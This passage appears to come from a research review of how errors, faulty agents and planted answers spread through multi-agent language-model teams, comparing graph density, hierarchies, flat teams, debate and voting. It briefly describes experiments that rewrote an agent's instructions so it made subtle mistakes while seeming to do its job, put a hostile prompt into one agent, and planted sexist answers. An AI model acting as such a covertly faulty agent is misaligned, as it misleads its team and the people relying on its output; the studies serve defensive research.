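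The boundary at R = 1 is less sharp in a finite team, where some outbreaks occur below it and many runs above it have none. Niu and colleagues simulated the spread 500 times for each setting and counted an outbreak whenever at least 7 of the 32 agents became infectious. At q = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6 percent of runs with 16 neighbours and in 19.6 percent with 30, where R is 1.20. At q = 2/3, the figures were 26.6 and 58.4 percent.

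The result also depends on requiring every agent to be accurate. If only the final answer matters, sixteen agents can each send an answer to a seventeenth over one-way links, and the seventeenth can reach 90 percent accuracy by majority vote. This graph has no loops, so its spectral radius is 0.

More seriously, the two halves of the model describe different agents. An agent that takes the majority of 17 answers would outvote a single false one. But in the propagation half, as in Xie and colleagues' model, correct answers from other neighbours do not protect an agent from a false one, so the model probably overstates the harm a link does when agents compare answers.

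### When each sender has a fixed allowance

So far a new link has carried as much exposure as the existing ones. Niu and colleagues also consider senders with a fixed total allowance b, which each splits equally among its recipients. With k recipients, every link carries b/k, and the number of links cancels:

$$R = q \cdot \frac{b}{k} \cdot k = q\,b.$$

The theorem extends this to any directed graph in which every agent sends to at least one other. Each sender's shares add up to 1, and a matrix whose columns all add up to 1 has a spectral radius of 1. With b at 1.8, R is 0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 for the three values of q, whether agents have 8 neighbours or 30. Density can still affect how far an error spreads once it starts. In the simulations at q = 2/3, the chance of an outbreak ranged from 15.8 to 28.2 percent across degrees.

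Most real teams are closer to a fixed exposure per link. In a group chat, an agent writes a message once and the software copies the whole text into every reader's context, so adding a reader doesn't reduce what the others receive. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) measure the resources used by communication in much the same way, counting the full length of the message on every link.

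A fixed allowance better fits an agent that writes a separate message to each colleague under a cap on its total output. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* uses matched budgets, which are similar in that a larger team leaves fewer tokens (pieces of words) for each agent, but it divides the total among agents rather than recipients. Even under a cap, an agent could shorten a message considerably and still include a short claim such as "38 percent", so the dilution is probably weaker than the theorem assumes.

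Agents that receive messages have limits too. If an agent divided its attention equally among its incoming messages, the number of links would cancel out, as it does for senders. Xie and colleagues' codeword results suggest that agents partly divide their attention this way, because the fitted chance of adoption per message was lower in the mesh than in the chain, but not as low as an equal division would make it.

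### Six copies of grok-4.3

Niu and colleagues then tested whether adding links does harm with a real model, xAI's grok-4.3. Six copies worked on 36 invented tasks, each with two possible answers. The copies were connected in a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, a denser graph with four neighbours each, or a full mesh with five. The researchers planted a false answer in one agent and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it.

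| Neighbours per agent | Adoptions in the first step (36 tasks) | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

More links led to more adoptions of the false answer only because it reached more agents. The constant share of one third follows from the design. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and each false message had a stated reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever had the higher rating, or answered "unsure" when they tied. Only two of the six agents had sources rated below 0.80 (0.74 and 0.78), so only those two could adopt the error.

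The design also explains why the values in the last column stop rising. With four neighbours per agent, the error already reached every agent that would accept it. On the ring, agents with better sources sometimes blocked the error because it had no route around them.

The experiment therefore shows that grok-4.3 follows such a rule faithfully and that exposure to the false answer follows the expected arithmetic. It provides little evidence of how often the model would adopt an ordinary mistake. It also can't measure the benefit of links, because only agents that had adopted the false answer sent messages, so no extra link carried a correct answer.

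### When agents make the same mistakes

The benefit side rests on independent errors, and copies of one model don't have them. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, bet on answers to factual questions. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of about 0.70. They converted this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

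$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

where ρ is now the error correlation, not the spectral radius. Ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the measured figure stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 from 5 agents to 40. A market of ten was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one agent alone. The questions target popular misconceptions, which may make the correlation higher than it would be elsewhere.

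Using different models helps less than one might hope. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.40 between models from four families, so ten such agents are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model distinct roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation to 0.44.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a panel of nine stronger models from seven families was also worth only about two independent votes. On one set of language-reasoning questions, the panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent if the models' errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one question in eleven. Using more accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such models share more of their errors.

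A formula from Liu, Kong and Pei shows what this does to the minimum degree. Suppose that with probability ρ all the agents give the same answer, and otherwise they answer independently. The accuracy of the majority is then

$$\rho\,p + (1-\rho)\,Q(d).$$

Putting the measured correlations into the 32-agent example gives the following accuracies.

| Error correlation | 16 neighbours | 31 neighbours (full mesh) | Unlimited neighbours |
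|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 90.1% | 95.8% | 100% |
| 0.4 (different models) | 80.0% | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| 0.7 (copies of one model) | 72.5% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

The 32 agents cannot reach the 90 percent target once the correlation passes 0.19, and no team of any size can reach it once the correlation passes 0.29. No k\* exists in those cases, so no graph is acceptable even if errors never spread. A different form of dependence would change these thresholds but not the direction of the effect. When the agents are copies of one model, extra links soon stop helping, but each one still adds a risk of spreading errors.

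This argument applies mainly to agents that answer the same question from the same knowledge. If the agents have read different documents, their errors are probably less correlated, and a link may give an agent facts it couldn't have produced itself.

### Sparser is not always safer

The propagation model also assumes that each exposure acts independently. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured adoption directly by telling a small model how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature. The chance of adoption typically rose steeply once several peers had accepted the claim. A plausible claim needed three accepting peers if they were described as experts, or about nine if they were described as unreliable.

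When agents need several endorsements before they adopt a claim, the arrangement of the links matters as well as their number. Banerjee and Moghaddas compared networks of 30 agents with equal numbers of links. Claims on the edge of spreading reached 67 percent of agents when an agent's neighbours tended to be linked to one another, and 43 percent when most links were random. A tightly linked group can supply several endorsements, which one isolated neighbour can't.

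Extra links can even make it harder for a claim to spread. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after seeing how many of their contacts had shared it. On random networks, three of the four posts spread more easily when agents had five contacts on average than when they had two. The fourth, about gun rights, spread less easily. To reach half the network, it needed about 3 percent of agents to share it initially when they averaged two contacts, and 6 percent when they averaged five.

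The difference lies in how much one contact influences an agent. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared the gun post 82 percent of the time and the other posts at most 23 percent of the time. A claim that agents accept from one contact already spreads well on a sparse network, and adding contacts who haven't shared it probably hinders its spread. The mathematical analysis in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) likewise finds that more connections can help or hinder a cascade, depending on how many agents need very little persuasion.

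A consensus can also be easier to overturn in a sparse network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, let up to 100,000 simulated agents settle on one of two words, using response patterns taken from four language models. In populations of 10,000, they then added a minority that always used the other word. For most of the models, a smaller minority was enough to flip the consensus in a sparse network than in a fully connected one. One likely reason is that a few stubborn agents can surround a neighbour in a sparse network, whereas in a fully connected one every agent keeps meeting members of the majority.

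None of these three experiments had a correct answer for the agents to find, so they show how agreement spreads but not whether a team working on a task gets more answers right.

### Changing one agent's answer

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured both the harm and the benefit of adding links on the same kind of team. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The researchers collected 500 questions that the team got right and 500 that it got wrong.

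They tested the teams counterfactually, changing what one agent wrote while keeping the graph and the question the same, and checking whether the team's final answer flipped. They made one agent give a wrong answer on questions the team had got right, and gave one agent the right answer on questions the team had got wrong. They repeated this on graphs of varying density, between a full graph and a chain. A graph's score is the average number of flips per agent, with each agent's flips divided by the square root of its number of links.

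The chain scored up to 19 percent lower than the full graph on spreading errors, but the full graph scored 10.5 percent higher than the chain on spreading right answers. Both figures understate the effect of the links, because the scoring weights an agent in the full graph at only 0.45, compared with 0.71 or 1 in the chain. Accuracy was highest at a moderate density of links, where the team blocked some errors and still let most right answers spread.

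A second set of tests, with GPT-4o on six benchmarks, supports the same conclusion, though the differences are small. Random graphs averaged 85.3 percent, the chain 84.5 and the full graph 82.2. Sampling several answers from one model and taking the most common one scored 83.9 percent, also above the full graph. But debate, in which agents usually read all the others, scored 87.5 percent, so how agents use their links can matter more than how many they have. Labels also differ between papers. Within a round, each agent in Shen and colleagues' full graph reads only the agents that came before it, which *COOP²* calls a chain.

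The chain's resistance to errors didn't extend to attacks. When Shen and colleagues put a hostile prompt into one agent, accuracy fell by up to 11.8 percent in the chain and the tree. They recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones. A designer who chooses the links by hand would need to know beforehand which agents are likely to be wrong. Their system, EIB-Learner, learns to choose the links for each question, and it averaged 91.4 percent accuracy.

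Later results give the moderate-density finding only weak support. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge whether news claims were true. With GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 0.79 with two neighbours to 0.85 with six, and the agents agreed sooner, but agents in denser graphs were also more likely to agree confidently on a wrong answer. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because accuracy still varied between 0.78 and 0.83 with the number of neighbours when the update rule gave neighbours no weight.

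*MOC* (2026) reports programming accuracy of 82.9, 84.8 and 84.2 percent for teams with 30, 50 and 70 percent of the possible links. The test has 164 problems, so the highest and lowest scores differ by only three problems, which is weak evidence that the middle density is best. When agents could also receive information from teammates two links away, the sparsest graph did best.

Pruning links can help, but it can't correct an error that the remaining agents already share. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes four cases in which a cost-cutting method removed one agent and two of three links. In one case, the team's answer changed from wrong to right. In another, the answer stayed wrong because the remaining agents shared the error.

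## Do hierarchies contain errors better than flat teams?

Hierarchies contain errors better than flat teams in some comparisons and far worse in others. In one, hierarchies lost less accuracy to a faulty agent than any other structure did. In another, hierarchies completed 3 percent of their tasks when messages went wrong, while flat teams completed 53 percent. Differences in what the coordinator reads explain much of the disagreement. A coordinator that receives several versions of the same work can compare them, but one with a single worker and a single link has nothing to compare. If the coordinator itself is wrong, its error reaches every agent below it.

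### A judge with two answers to compare

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the earliest of these comparisons, using the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, two for each of three structures. In some runs they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes while still seeming to do its job. In others they left the agent unchanged and put errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message it sent.

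The systems wrote code, solved trick arithmetic problems, translated ambiguous sentences and judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Each task was scored from 0 to 100. A faulty agent lowered scores by an average of 5.5 points in the hierarchies, 10.5 in the flat teams and 23.7 in the pipelines, across both models and both ways of introducing faults. Without a faulty agent, the three structures scored within three points of one another.

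But systems with the same label differed a good deal. The next table gives the code-writing scores with GPT-3.5 before and after the researchers put errors into the faulty agent's messages. These errors left the syntax valid but made the code do the wrong thing.

| System | Label | Agents | Faulty agent | Agent that answers last | Score before | Score after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
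| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder | Tester | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | User | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | Debater | Judge | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | Critic | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |

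AgentVerse, a hierarchy, lost the same number of points as MetaGPT, a pipeline, though MetaGPT started lower and so lost a larger share of its score. Most of the hierarchies' advantage on this task comes from MAD, in which two agents debate under a judge. When one debater is faulty, the judge can still compare its answer with a sound one from the other.

Huang and colleagues explain the result in much the same way. They say the higher-level agent has an advantage because it sees several agents' versions of the same subtask. In the two pipelines, only the faulty agent writes code, so a tester who reads it has no second version to compare it with. The experiment therefore varies the amount of duplicated work along with the structure, and either could explain the gap. Team size also varies, so one faulty agent makes up half of the Camel team but only a fifth of the MetaGPT team.

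The choice of systems also makes the averages less reliable. Self-collaboration and SPP only write code, so the linear and flat results on the other three tasks each come from a single system.

An outside check can matter more than the team's structure. When the researchers planted syntax errors instead, AgentVerse lost 29.3 points, but Self-collaboration lost only 0.6 because it has a compiler that catches code that won't run.

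One smaller experiment better isolates the effect of topology. Four GPT-3.5 agents worked on the arithmetic problems, either as a star with one leader and three workers or as a full mesh. The star's score fell from 36 to 30 with rewritten instructions and to 28 with planted errors. The same changes lowered the mesh's score from 28 to 20 and 16. This favours the star, but the evidence is very weak. The test has only 50 problems, each worth two points, so the mesh lost just one more problem than the star in the first case and two more in the second.

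Hierarchies still lost the least when the model was changed to LLaMA-3.1-70B, dropping 9.2 points under rewritten instructions and 20.5 under planted errors. Pipelines did worst under rewritten instructions (61.9 points lost, compared with 37.8 for flat teams), but flat teams did worst under planted errors (40.2, compared with 35.1 for pipelines).

### What an amplification of 17.2 measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports what looks most like a direct answer. Relative to a single-agent baseline of 1, it gives error amplification as 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized teams. At face value, a centralized team with a coordinator contains errors almost twice as well as a decentralized team that debates.

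Each team had three working agents. In the independent team, they worked alone, and an aggregator joined their answers without comparing them. In the decentralized team, they read one another's answers over three rounds of debate. The centralized team had an orchestrator that assigned work and reviewed the results for up to five rounds, and the hybrid team added some direct messages between workers. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the tasks included financial analysis, web research and crafting items in the game Minecraft. Nobody planted faults, so the agents made all the errors themselves.

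The figure of 17.2 is puzzling because independent agents are linked only to the aggregator, not to one another. One agent's error can get into the combined answer, but no other agent can adopt it, so the figure doesn't measure an error cascade.

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations (combinations of model, team and benchmark) and attributed the 17.2 to unchecked propagation of errors. An expanded version covers 260 configurations and keeps all four figures, but calls them "trace-level" amplification. This measures how much extra computing work comes from failures of coordination, as estimated from the tokens in the logs. The new version also defines a separate task-level factor, which is what most readers would expect the term to mean:

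$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1-P_{\text{team}}}{1-P_{\text{single}}},$$

where P is the share of tasks completed. The paper puts this factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculating it from the average success rates gives slightly lower values.

| Team | Trace-level amplification | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
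| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

A single agent fails 53.4 percent of the time, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. The 17.2 figure therefore can't mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. The decentralized team also has nearly twice the trace-level amplification of the centralized team, yet it completes slightly more tasks.

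There are other reasons not to rely on the trace-level figures. In the paper's regression, error amplification by itself didn't significantly predict success once the model included the other measures of coordination (p = 0.658). The researchers also applied the same four values to every benchmark, so expanding the paper from four benchmarks to six didn't test those values again. Finally, the independent team has the highest value on a measure of coordination failures, although the paper's count of error types puts its rate of such failures at zero.

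That count is better evidence for the coordinator. Agents left out facts or requirements they had already established in 24.1 percent of cases in independent teams, 11.2 percent in decentralized teams and 8.3 percent in centralized ones. They contradicted themselves in 16.8, 11.5 and 9.1 percent, respectively. The rate of accumulated arithmetic errors was 23.2 percent in independent teams and 18.3 percent in both other types. Having some agent compare the answers seems to help quite a lot, but using a coordinator instead of a peer lowers the error rates by at most three percentage points.

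The task mattered far more than whether the team was centralized or decentralized. On financial analysis, the centralized team scored 63.1 percent and the decentralized team 60.9, while a single agent scored 34.9. Different agents could look into regulatory news, company filings and operations in parallel, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In Minecraft crafting, where each step depends on the one before, the single agent scored 56.8 percent, the decentralized team 33.2 and the centralized team 28.2. The orchestrator had divided work that didn't need dividing, such as by assigning one agent to look up a recipe that any agent could see immediately.

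### A supervisor with one worker

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that flat teams completed tasks despite faulty messages far more often than sequential or hierarchical teams. The study left the agents unchanged and damaged the messages between them, which could be lost entirely or in part, delayed, altered or replaced with an old message. It covered more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. In the main experiment, 15,882 faults reached their target. Flat teams still completed the task in 53.0 percent of these runs, compared with 3.3 percent for sequential teams and 3.2 percent for hierarchical ones.

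The wirings behind these labels are unusual:

- In the sequential team, a planner sends a request to a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the decision.
- The flat team is the same pipeline with one extra link, which takes the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent.
- In the hierarchical team, a supervisor gives the task to one worker, gets the evidence back, checks it and decides.

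The flat team is thus a pipeline with a bypass, and most of its agents never exchange messages as peers. The judge in MAD benefited from seeing a second version of the work, but the hierarchy's supervisor never sees one because it has only one worker.

Zhou and colleagues also damaged messages at different stages, which makes it possible to see where the flat team's advantage arises.

| Fault | Flat team's gain over the sequential team | Flat team's gain over the hierarchical team |
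|---|---|---|
| Request to the worker lost | within 0.5 points | within 0.5 points |
| Result of a tool call lost | within 0.7 points | within 0.7 points |
| Result of a tool call altered | within 0.3 points | within 0.3 points |
| Worker's evidence lost | 66.5 points | 66.6 points |
| Worker's evidence altered | 42.3 points | 41.3 points |

The bypass carries the worker's evidence, as it was before the fault, to the deciding agent, so that agent still has a copy if the evidence is lost on its way to the verifier. If the worker never received the request, neither route helps because there is no evidence to send.

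Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affected the evidence handoff, where the flat team has a spare link. This mix inflates the flat team's average gain over the sequential team, which would be about 22 points rather than 50 if the five faults in the table were equally common.

The scoring also makes a broken handoff more likely to fail a run, because some tasks count as a success only if the expected evidence supports the answer. In one run, the team correctly answered a question about Reddit but still failed because a message had left out three required pieces of evidence.

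A team can also recover without a second path. In website administration, the worker looks things up repeatedly, so it often gets another chance to see what it missed. With DeepSeek, the sequential and hierarchical teams succeeded in 72.2 and 62.5 percent of runs, respectively, after losing the result of a tool call, but in none after losing the final evidence. According to the logs, the same kind of table arrived later in 82 of the 110 runs with a lost result, and 74 of those 82 runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. Runs that lost the final evidence didn't recover because the worker had finished its lookups by the final handoff, and no run went back to them.

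A spare copy of the evidence helps only if the agent that receives both versions notices that they differ and uses the right one. When part of the evidence was missing from the message to the verifier, every flat run on software repair failed, although the deciding agent also had the complete version. Altered evidence caused failure in 3.1 percent of the flat software repair runs but in 99.6 percent of the shopping runs. When a fault hit every path that carried evidence, the flat team failed in all 18 runs.

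Zhou and colleagues then compared changing the wiring with changing the model. Across 1,408 matched cases, switching to the flat wiring turned 19.3 to 27.0 percent of failures into successes, while switching the model did so for only 0.2 to 4.5 percent. This difference should be expected for this kind of fault, since no model can read a message that never arrived. It doesn't show that wiring matters more than the model when agents make the mistakes themselves. The model mattered even here once the evidence got through. Among flat runs that would have succeeded without a fault, the share that failed ranged from 36.8 to 61.6 percent depending on the model. For the other two wirings, it was about 97 percent with every model.

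### When the coordinator is wrong

In the experiments so far, the fault was mostly in a worker or in a message being sent up the hierarchy. A fault at the top is different because the other agents take their instructions from there.

Huang and colleagues tested this by making a higher-level agent faulty instead of a worker. In MetaGPT, the code-writing score was 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. In Camel, it was 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty "user", the agent that instructs the assistant. In AgentVerse, they also made two agents faulty at once. With planted errors, accuracy on the arithmetic problems was 14 percent when the solver and critic were faulty and 12 percent when the solver and planner were, a difference of one problem. With rewritten instructions, the figures were 14 and 2 percent. A faulty planner seems to do more damage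 than a faulty critic, though these samples are small.

Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) test this more systematically in *Corrupting Ties*. Five copies of one model read a person's profile and answered a yes-or-no question: whether the person earns more than $50,000, will commit another crime within two years, or will return to hospital within 30 days. Each question had 1,000 profiles, half of them women's. The researchers replaced an agent's answer with a sexist one that was always yes for men and no for women, justified by a crude stereotype. They ran each team with and without the replacement and counted how many later decisions changed.

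They used small and mid-sized models from the Qwen and Gemma families and five wirings:

- In the **fully connected** network, all agents answered independently, then revised twice after reading the other four. A majority vote decided.
- The **mesh** was the same, except that each agent read only three others.
- In the **star**, the central agent answered first. Four outer agents read its answer and replied, and the central agent then made the final decision.
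- In the **chain**, each agent read only the answer before its own, and the last agent decided.
- The **cycle** was a chain whose last answer went back to the first agent for a final decision.

With Qwen3-8B, replacing the first answer of the star's central agent changed about 27 percent of the outer agents' decisions and about 22 percent of the final decisions. Replacing the answers of one, two or three outer agents changed almost none of the final decisions, and replacing all four changed only about 13.5 percent.

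One wrong answer from the central agent did more harm than four from outer agents. The central agent's answer reaches everyone, and the replies it gets back can appear to support that answer. Part of the effect may come from the speaking order, because each outer agent read the central agent's answer before forming its own. If the outer agents had answered first, a wrong central answer would probably have swayed fewer of them.

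Overall, agents changed their decisions most in sequential networks and least in the fully connected network and the mesh. In the chain, a sexist answer from the first agent changed about 25 percent of the second agent's decisions, and one from the second agent changed 32 percent of the third's. In the fully connected network and the mesh, few decisions changed until the researchers had replaced the answers of four out of five agents. Even then, the average agent changed only 12 percent of its later decisions in the fully connected network and 10 percent in the mesh.

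Several differences between these teams favor the mesh. An agent in the chain reads one answer before it has its own, so if that answer is wrong, it has no other to compare it with. An agent in the mesh answers first and then reads three answers from its colleagues, most of which are usually sound. The final vote gives further protection. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra links from the effects of answering first and voting.

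The effect of a bad answer generally faded as it moved down the chain, probably because every agent had the full profile and could judge it independently. Agents in a pipeline that divides up the work often don't have all the information they would need to do this. Bad answers near the end changed a larger share of later decisions, since fewer agents came after them. With Gemma-4-26B-A4B, replacing the first agent's answer changed 17 percent of later decisions on average, compared with 30 percent for the fourth agent's.

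Oddly, the first agent's final decisions in the cycle changed in about 14 percent of cases when the last agent gave the sexist answer, but in 28 percent when the second-to-last agent gave it. Chataigner and colleagues offer only a possible explanation, which is that the first agent recognised a blatant stereotype when it read one directly, but not after another agent had put it in more reasonable words. This would be the same problem as in the water report, where A4's sensible recommendation didn't show that it was based on a misread table.

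Qwen3-8B moved towards the sexist answers, but Gemma-4-26B-A4B often moved away from them in the chain and the cycle, so its decisions changed without the bias spreading. Some other models, such as Qwen3.5-9B, changed many answers between runs with no replacement, which makes their results hard to interpret.

### Decisions that change without moving the score

Chataigner and colleagues counted changed decisions because averages can hide them. One of their fairness measures, the equal opportunity difference, compares the share of men who get a yes with the share of women who do, among people for whom the right answer is yes.

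Suppose a team says yes to 150 of the 250 women who earn more than $50,000. A planted answer then changes 50 of those decisions to no and 50 of the other 100 to yes. The team still says yes to 60 percent of the women, so the measure doesn't change, even though 100 women got a different decision. Accuracy also stays the same when as many decisions go from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

With Gemma-4-12B in the chain, the fairness score barely changed, so the team looked robust. But when the researchers replaced the fourth agent's answer, up to 20 percent of the final decisions flipped.

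Majority voting hides some of the changes in individual agents' decisions. When researchers replaced four answers in the first round of revision in a mesh of Qwen3-8B agents, the average agent changed 10 percent of its decisions, but the majority decision changed in only 5 percent of cases. This protects the people concerned, since the vote is what affects them. But someone monitoring the team through its final decisions would see only about half of the disturbance.

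The same problem affects Huang and colleagues' comparison, which uses net changes in score. A planted error sometimes improved the result. In one Camel run, an agent noticed the planted error and asked for a correction, and the new code also fixed an existing bug. A small average drop can therefore mean that errors did little, or that improvements in some cases offset harm in others. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by matching runs and counting changes in each direction. When evidence went missing, switching from the sequential to the flat wiring fixed 584 failed runs and caused no new failures.

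### Comparing versions and adding paths

Set side by side, the four studies hardly test the same question.

| Study | "Hierarchical" or star wiring | "Flat" or peer wiring | Fault | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Two debaters and a judge, or a four-agent team with a planner | Two agents in conversation, or several personas of one model | One faulty agent | Hierarchical |
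| *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* | An orchestrator and three workers | Three agents in a debate | The agents' own mistakes | About equal |
| Zhou and colleagues | A supervisor and one worker | A pipeline with one extra link | Lost or damaged messages | Flat, if the fault hits the evidence handoff |
| Chataigner and colleagues | A central agent and four outer ones | Five agents that read three or four others, then vote | Planted sexist answers | Flat, if the fault is at the star's centre |

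The results fit together better when teams are grouped by whether any agent could compare separate attempts at the same work. MAD's judge could, as could the agents in the fully connected network and the mesh, and these teams held up well with or without a coordinator. The independent team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* had three agents, but their answers were never compared, and it did worst.

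In the water report example, suppose A1 coordinates the team and asks both A2 and A3 to read the table of leaks. If A2 reports 38 percent and A3 reports 18, A1 can see that something is wrong and go back to the records. If A1 asks only A2, it has no second figure to compare with the 38 percent, and the hierarchy offers no more protection than a pipeline. Peers would benefit just as much as A1 from having two readings. In either case, the benefit depends on A2 and A3 making different mistakes, and copies of one model often make the same ones.

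Zhou and colleagues' extra link protects against lost or damaged messages by giving the deciding agent another copy of the same work. Suppose A2 reads the table correctly but its message to A1 never arrives. A direct link from A2 to A6, which writes the summary, would still deliver the figure. But if A2 misread the table, the same link would bring A6 a second copy of the incorrect 38 percent, which A6 might take for confirmation. To guard against misreadings, the team needs another agent to read the table.

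If A1 itself misreads the table and puts 38 percent in the outline, a second path from A1 only spreads the figure further. The outer agents can correct it if they have the records and write down their own readings before they see the outline. In Chataigner and colleagues' study, the outer agents had the full profile but read the centre's answer first, and more than a quarter of their decisions changed.

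## Does debate correct errors or spread agreement?

Debate both corrects errors and spreads agreement, and in most published tests it does no better than a vote over answers that agents wrote independently. In Chataigner and colleagues' study, the teams that best withstood planted answers read one another's answers and also voted. Studies that separate the two mostly attribute the benefit to the vote. The main exception is tasks in which no agent has enough information to answer alone, because a vote can't combine facts that agents haven't shared.

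### Debate against a plain vote

Du and colleagues made an influential early case for debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), Yao, Shang and colleagues describe the method as a debate among peers that usually ends in a majority vote, with each agent shown the others' solutions as "additional advice". The hope was that agents that made different mistakes would find the flaws in one another's reasoning, and early systems of this kind did improve scores on factual and mathematical questions.

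A debate that ends in a vote may beat a single agent because of the vote alone. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this in *Debate or Vote* by comparing debates among five copies of a small model with a vote over the copies' first answers. Their seven question sets covered arithmetic, word problems, medicine, formal logic, common sense and preferences between chatbot replies.

| Average accuracy | One agent | Best debate | Same debate, five rounds | Vote without debate |
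|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 73.8% (full mesh, two rounds) | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% (sparse graph, two rounds) | 67.5% | 72.4% |

Debate beat the single agent, but the vote beat debate, and longer debates did worse. With Qwen, the vote's whole lead comes from arithmetic, where it scored 99 percent and the two-round debate scored 76. Over the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2 percent and the debate 73.4. With Llama, the vote still leads by 2.3 points when arithmetic is excluded.

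Debates did worst when a central agent combined the others' answers in every round. These debates averaged between 65.5 and 66.7 percent with Qwen, lower than a single agent. Choi and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen2.5-32B on two datasets, and on both, the vote and the best debate scored within half a point of each other.

One result favoured debate. When the copies of Qwen took on roles such as doctor and psychologist, full-mesh debate scored 84.2 percent on the medical questions and voting scored 82.4 percent. The roles may not explain the difference, because debate was also slightly ahead on these questions without them. On word problems, a team with mixed roles scored 93.7 percent by voting and at most 89.0 percent by debating.

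### A debate that leaves the average unchanged

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. For each answer it reads from another agent, it adds one unit of weight to that answer.

Let S be the agent's total weight and p the share on the correct answer. If the agent reads n answers, and each is correct with average probability $\bar p$, its expected belief in the correct answer after reading them is

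$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{Sp + n\bar p}{S+n}.$$

When the colleagues are on average as reliable as the agent, $\bar p$ equals p and the expression reduces to p. The belief may rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value doesn't change, which makes the process a martingale.

Suppose an agent has three units of weight on the right answer and two on a wrong one, so p, its probability of answering correctly, is 0.6. It reads answers from five equally reliable colleagues and adds one unit of weight to an answer each time a colleague gives it. On average three are right, so the weights become six and four and p stays at 0.6. If four are right, p rises to 0.7, and if only two are, it falls to 0.5.

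Debate can make a team's majority vote less accurate even when it leaves each agent's average accuracy unchanged. Five independent agents that are each right 60 percent of the time produce a correct majority 68 percent of the time. If debate brings all five to the same answer but leaves each agent's average accuracy at 60 percent, the vote is right only 60 percent of the time.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a correct answer with a sound proof has no more influence than a wrong one with a bad proof. Choi and colleagues support this assumption by showing that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, though it fails if models can recognise a good argument. Qwen's arithmetic results also don't fit well with debate being neutral. After three rounds, the team's vote was right 67 percent of the time,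 compared with 81 percent for one agent working alone, so debate probably reduced accuracy there.

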